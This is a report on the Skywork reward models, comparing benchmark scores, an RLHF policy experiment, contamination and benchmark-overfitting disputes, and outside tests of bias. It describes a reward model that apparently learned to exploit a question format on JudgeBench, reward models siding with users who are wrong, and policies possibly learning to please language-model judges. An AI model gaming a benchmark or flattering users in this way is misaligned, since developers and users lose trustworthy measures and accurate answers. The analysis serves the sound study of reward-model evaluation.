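The Llama 8B model beats the much larger INF-ORM by 12 points on average but by only 1.3 on RewardBench. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would rank the 1.7B model well below INF-ORM, although the smaller model scores higher on five of the seven benchmarks.

Reward models are known to favor style over correctness, and the clearest sign of progress on this fault is on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The Llama 8B model gets 86.5 percent of these pairs right, and the 40M variant gets 93.5 percent. The 2024 Gemma model gets 42.1 percent, and the best earlier model in the comparison gets 62.8 percent.

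The best-of-N results also improved. On RMB's best-of-N questions, the Llama 8B model scored 82.6 and the 40M variant 86.4, while GPT-4o scored 66.1 and the 2024 Gemma model 61.5. On PPE's checkable answers, the V2 models chose better answers as the number of candidates grew, except for the 1.7B model on one set of science questions. Many earlier reward models had failed to improve in this way on the coding prompts.

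JudgeBench also includes results for models that reason at length before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, averages 86.2, slightly ahead of the 40M variant's 83.4. The variant is better on knowledge questions (79.9 against 67.5) and worse on code (85.7 against 100). These averages weight each subject equally, whereas the official score weights each question equally. In the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang used the official method and got 82 percent for the variant, just above o3-mini's 80.9 percent on the leaderboard. The reward model also uses far less compute, since o3-mini writes thousands of tokens for each question.

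The base model matters as well as the data. Qwen3 8B was trained on the same 26 million pairs as Llama 8B but scores 6.5 points lower on average, and it gets 70.1 percent on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Skywork also trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the new data, and that model averages 82.8. Gemma 2 9B allows a rough test of the data, because *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained the same base model on Skywork's older 80,000 pairs. That version scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, against 86.1 with the new data. The training settings may have differed, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by settings alone.

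The new models get much of their ability from the language models that labelled their data. Liu and colleagues had those language models judge the benchmarks as a group, and the group averaged 86.0, almost exactly the Llama 8B model's score. The group scored higher than even the 40M variant on JudgeBench and PPE's checkable answers, and lower on the other five tests. The V2 models thus put most of the group's ability into a single model small enough to score millions of answers during RLHF.

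By 2026, other approaches had caught up with the standard Llama 8B model. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a general language model evaluation instructions and tools to use as each question required. With Qwen3.5-27B, this system averaged 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 85.6 for V2's Llama 8B model. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 83.9 without the added instructions and tools. The 40M variant isn't in that comparison, but its published scores on the same three tests average 88.6.

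The gains across seven benchmarks did not extend to IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. The Llama 8B model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.133 with the correct ones, compared with 0.524 for Skill-RM. But the three other reward models of the ordinary scoring kind did even worse.

Liu and colleagues also compared the reward models with human judgments on an internal test set. The Llama 8B model agreed with people 81.2 percent of the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 74.3 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.1 percent. This comparison is useful because many benchmark labels come from programs or language models. But the same team supplied both the training labels and the test, so the test may favour that team's idea of a good answer. The comparison also includes none of the earlier reward models.

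### Whether better scores led to better policies

In the July 2025 abstract, Liu and colleagues mention best-of-N but claim nothing about training policies with the new reward models. The ICLR 2026 abstract, under the new title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, adds a claim of "strong downstream performance". The March 2026 revision contains an RLHF experiment that supports this claim.

The team first trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning with each of four Skywork reward models and evaluated the resulting policies on four tests of chat and instruction following: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard. The last two columns give average scores on these tests.

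| Reward model | RewardBench | Seven-benchmark average | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 2024, Llama 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The seven-benchmark average ranks the four reward models in the right order for both policies. RewardBench ranks the 2024 Gemma model above V2's Qwen3 4B, although the Qwen3 model produced better policies. Using the higher RM-Bench score for v0.2 would raise its average to 70.2 and leave the order unchanged. With the best reward model, both policies scored slightly higher than the official chat versions from Meta and Alibaba, which scored 40.2 and 51.2.

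This is the best evidence that the broad gains matter in practice. Policies here kept improving up to the highest benchmark score, whereas in Malik and colleagues' experiment they stopped improving once reward models reached a moderate score.

However, the experiment used only four reward models. A random ranking of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, and the second policy isn't an independent check because it uses the same reward models. RewardBench's ranking reversed only one neighbouring pair, while RewardBench 2, PPE's human votes, RMB and JudgeBench each gave the correct order on their own. The experiment therefore favours newer tests over RewardBench, but it can't show that averaging seven tests works better than choosing one good one.

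The set-up may also have favoured the V2 models. Liu's team built all four reward models and took the RLHF prompts from its own pool of preference data. It trained the V2 models on a filtered version of that pool, but the 2024 models on only a small part of it. Malik and colleagues had found that PPO works better when the reward model has been trained on similar prompts, so some of V2's advantage may come from familiarity with the prompts. Language models also supplied most of V2's new labels and scored the policies' answers in the final tests, so the policies may have learned to give answers that language models rate highly as well as answers that people prefer.

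The weakest reward model lowered the Llama policy's score from 33.2 to 31.6, so skipping reinforcement learning would have been better, but it raised the Qwen policy's score from 40.0 to 45.9. A benchmark score that doesn't depend on the policy can't predict this difference. The difference fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

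The experiment shows no sign of the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found, in which reward models built on Llama Instruct barely improved a policy with different later training. V2's Llama 8B model, also built on Llama Instruct, raised the Llama policy by 7.7 points and was the best reward model for the Qwen policy too. The Qwen result is a weak test, because the only Qwen-based alternative was half the size and scored 8 points lower on the benchmarks. V2's Qwen3 8B model would have made a fairer comparison, but the team did not train a policy with it. The Llama result is harder to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' advice against using a finished reward model from another lineage. However, their nine outcome tests covered more than chat and instruction following, and a reward model could improve a policy's chat answers while doing little for its mathematics or code.

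## The view that public scores can rise without a better reward model

A benchmark score shows how a reward model will handle new questions only if the model wasn't prepared for the benchmark's questions. This can happen by accident, when training data contains test prompts, or gradually, when a developer keeps whatever data and settings raise the score. Critics have raised both possibilities about Skywork's models.

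### The overlap found in 2024

Soon after the first Skywork models topped RewardBench, Nathan Lambert learned that their training data shared prompts with the benchmark. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert (writing as natolambert) traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a developer gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model makes up a question and then answers it. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts, which Llama could then have reproduced as if they were new.

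Lambert's script flagged any two prompts that shared a run of at least seven words. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, or 23 percent. Because the script compared only prompts, a match didn't mean the right answer had leaked. Magpie Ultra has its own answers, and the "chosen" one was selected using ArmoRM's scores.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the team responded by removing the 4,957 matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which cut the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The team called the remaining set of about 77,000 pairs v0.2. When it retrained both models on the cleaned data, the overall score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model.

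| RewardBench category | Pairs | Pairs with a matching prompt | Change, 8B model | Change, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 530 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

After the cleaning, the Reasoning score rose for both models. If the overlap had inflated the scores, Reasoning should have fallen most, because 37 percent of its pairs had a matching prompt. Chat Hard, which had put the 27B model in first place, had few matches. The model still led the 2024 runner-up by 5.1 points in Chat Hard after the cleaning.

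Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs trained models toward preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. Their later results support this. For the V2 paper, they trained several reward models, each on a single dataset. The model trained on Magpie Ultra scored 68.1 on RewardBench, while those trained on three other Magpie datasets all scored above 87. Magpie Ultra therefore seems to have been poor training data, whether or not its prompts matched the benchmark's.

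The retraining is inconclusive because each model was run only once and gained only about half a point. The team also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which may itself have raised the scores. A useful control would have been to remove 4,957 Magpie Ultra pairs that had no matching prompts. If the scores had risen just as much, poor labels would be the likely explanation.

Other popular datasets had the same problem, as the 2024 paper's counts show:

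| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's 700,000-pair mix | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

The RLHFlow mix overlapped with more of RewardBench than Skywork's data did, yet the models Skywork trained on that mix scored only 86.9 and 88.1. Matching prompts are therefore not enough to produce a high score. The table also shows that v0.2 still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, because the team had cleaned only the Magpie Ultra part. When the team removed every pair with a matching prompt, the results stayed almost the same.

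### Tuning to a benchmark without copying it

Choosing the training data more carefully raised Skywork's scores by much more than removing the overlap did. The 2024 models that Liu and colleagues held back from release, partly because of possible overfitting, scored 96.8 with 27 billion parameters and 95.5 with 8 billion. The smaller one would have outscored INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that later reached 95.1.

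A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its questions, simply by comparing many models on it and keeping the best. Suppose eight equally good models would each get 90 percent of Chat Hard pairs right in the long run. With only 456 pairs, the typical random error in a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{456}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the eight scores would on average be about 2 points too high. The real effect is smaller, because similar models make many of the same mistakes. Luck of this kind could explain a gain of half a point overall, but hardly the 3 points that the 8B model gained. The new data must have taught the model something useful for RewardBench, though not necessarily anything useful elsewhere.

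Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for Ai2's own, which the team had trained for other purposes. They call this potential "metric capture", meaning that developers may have optimised for the first benchmark until its scores no longer reflected general quality. But Ai2's models share training code and a few datasets, which alone could make their scores agree more closely. Firmer evidence comes from tests built by other groups, where the high scorers on RewardBench led the low scorers by only about 2 points.

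### Wang's case against V2

The most detailed criticism of V2 is Zhilin Wang's blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, written within days of the V2 paper's release in July 2025. Wang is probably a competitor, since someone of the same name is first author of the paper on HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train one of the reward models that Skywork overtook in 2024.

Wang found the results too good to be true because V2 made large gains on every benchmark, even though the benchmarks correlate poorly with one another. Across earlier models, for example, the correlation between PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2 was only 0.03. The JudgeBench result looked especially suspicious because its questions require difficult reasoning and V2 gives its score without writing any reasoning.

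A weak correlation among older models doesn't rule out a model that does well on all seven benchmarks, since the group of language models that labelled V2's data averaged 86.0 on them. The answers V2 judges also include written reasoning, which makes judging them easier than solving the problem from scratch. Wang's objection that the paper had no RLHF experiment was fair in July 2025, but the 2026 revision added one.

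Wang also suspected that the Llama base model contributed to contamination, since the Llama version did much better than the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B. The post gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench for models trained on "the exact same preference data", but those figures compare Qwen3 with the 40M variant, which had 14 million extra pairs. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. The base model can't explain everything, because the original 2024 reward model started from the same version of Llama and scored 62.0 on JudgeBench, while V2's Llama version scored 80.0.

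Wang then tested for overfitting. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions are multiple-choice, and each ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in KKKKK. The instruction doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted it, removed the repeated letters from the answers, and retested five Skywork models.

| Skywork model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
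|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M variant | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, Llama 8B, original | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, Llama 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M variant lost 21 questions and fell behind the standard V2 Llama model, which lost 7. This suggests that the variant learned from the extra pairs to rely on the format of these questions. It doesn't show that the questions were in the training data, and Wang says only that the variant "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmarks. The test is small, so chance may also explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the extra pairs rigorously because of budget limits.

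The standard model's lead over the 2024 v0.2 model grew from 15.0 to 16.2 points when Wang removed the repeated letters. The test therefore gives reason to doubt the variant's record scores, but not the improvement from the first generation to the second.

Wang's wider complaint is secrecy. Lambert could find the 2024 overlap because Skywork had published its data. According to Wang, Skywork had not published V2's data by July 2025 and had no plans to. The 2026 revision lists the models as released but describes SynPref-40M only as collected and curated.

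Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't judge quality and honest sellers eventually leave. Leaderboard maintainers can flag contamination only when the training data is public, so only developers who publish theirs risk being flagged. Wang suggests labelling models by how open they are and keeping some test questions private. A third proposal is to train the same policy with each reward model and compare the results, though this would be expensive.

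### What V2's checks can catch

Before training V2, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with the opening prompt of any benchmark question. This filter was looser than Lambert's seven-word rule, and it could not flag a test prompt shorter than 13 words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

They later ran a much stricter check for shared runs of 5 to 13 words anywhere in a pair, including both answers. A large Qwen3 model then sorted the new matches into real copies and common phrases, and found no real copies. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the model's judgment, for which the paper gives no error rate.

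Liu and colleagues also point out that people usually agreed with the filter's decisions to keep or swap labels. This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but little evidence about contamination, because a copied test question with the correct label would pass the human check.

All of these checks can miss reworded questions. Wang notes that a language model can easily paraphrase a prompt, and that word matching can miss a multiple-choice question if its options are reordered. The checks also cover only Skywork's preference data, not the data Meta and Alibaba used to train the base models.

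Training and test data can also come from the same source without sharing any text. Liu and colleagues trained some reward models on one dataset each. The two that scored best on PPE's human votes had been trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which are also the source of that test. Across all seven benchmarks, those two models averaged only 61.7 and 62.5. Training on Arena votes is a sensible way to predict more Arena votes, but it makes the test weaker evidence about what people prefer elsewhere.

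The best evidence against contamination in V2 is its result on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues report that V2's Llama 8B model ranks first with 84.1, ahead of a 72B model at 82.1. Copied test questions are unlikely to explain that result, because most of the benchmark's prompts were previously unpublished and Ai2 released it only a month before the V2 paper.

However, V2's lead is smaller on RewardBench 2 than on most of the other tests. Its Llama 8B model beats INF-ORM by 7.6 points there, but by 9.8 to 19.0 points on five of the six tests that had been public since 2024. The exception is the original RewardBench, where scores were already close to the maximum. Some of the larger gains may come from familiarity with the older tests. Alternatively, INF-ORM may do unusually well on RewardBench 2 because its training data came from Skywork's 2024 collection, which suits Ai2's benchmarks.

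### Outside tests in 2026

Researchers outside Skywork have since tested both generations. *Patterning in Practice* supports the view that the first generation's weakness for style came from its data. In that study, Gemma 2 9B trained on the v0.2 pairs scored 87.6 percent on RM-Bench's easy pairs, 70.6 on normal ones and 42.4 on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork's own 27B model scored 88.9, 71.9 and 42.1. A different team thus got almost the same pattern with a model a third of the size, although both models belong to the Gemma 2 family.

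*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared RewardBench scores with social behaviour across 24 reward models and policies. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, morals and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of gender bias. Among the 13 purpose-built reward models, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.48.

The study examined five reward models more closely, including Skywork's 2024 8B model, v0.2. Of the five, it was the most accurate at preferring safe answers, at 92.2 percent, but it also had the strongest gender preference. When two sentences differed only in the gender of their pronouns, it scored the male version higher about 73 percent of the time. Adding an explicit instruction to the prompt reduced this to about 61 percent, so the size of the bias depends on the wording. RewardBench was never meant to measure gender bias,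 so the finding is evidence of a gap in its coverage rather than of an inflated score.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested three V2 models, one Ai2 model and an older model called DeBERTa. To measure sycophancy, they took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a user's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong. They also tested whether reward models favour confident wording only when an answer is right. In the last column of the table, a higher correlation means that confidence is a better guide to correctness.

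| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |

V2's two 8B models gave in to users who were wrong far less often than Ai2's model, and the Llama version had the strongest link between confidence and correctness. But the Qwen3 8B model gave in even less often than the Llama model, despite scoring 6.5 points lower across the seven benchmarks. So a higher benchmark score didn't mean a model was better in every respect.

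Other faults appeared in all five reward models. They scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when worded to express uncertainty. Adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Rewards also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models, and this effect was about as strong in the V2 models as in the older DeBERTa.

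Fein and colleagues also tested for length bias by comparing wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of correct answers. DeBERTa favoured long answers, but several of the newer reward models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the bias towards long answers had gone too far. A general bias against long answers can't explain V2's success on RM-Bench's hard pairs, though, because the Llama 8B model also gets 97.0 percent of the easy pairs right, and in those the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

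Fein and colleagues then reduced the length bias without retraining, by finding and removing the direction in each model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But when the reward models used this kind of correction to choose among 64 answers to new problems in school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Both differences are small, but a developer who kept only changes that raised the RewardBench 2 score would have rejected a correction that improved best-of-N accuracy.
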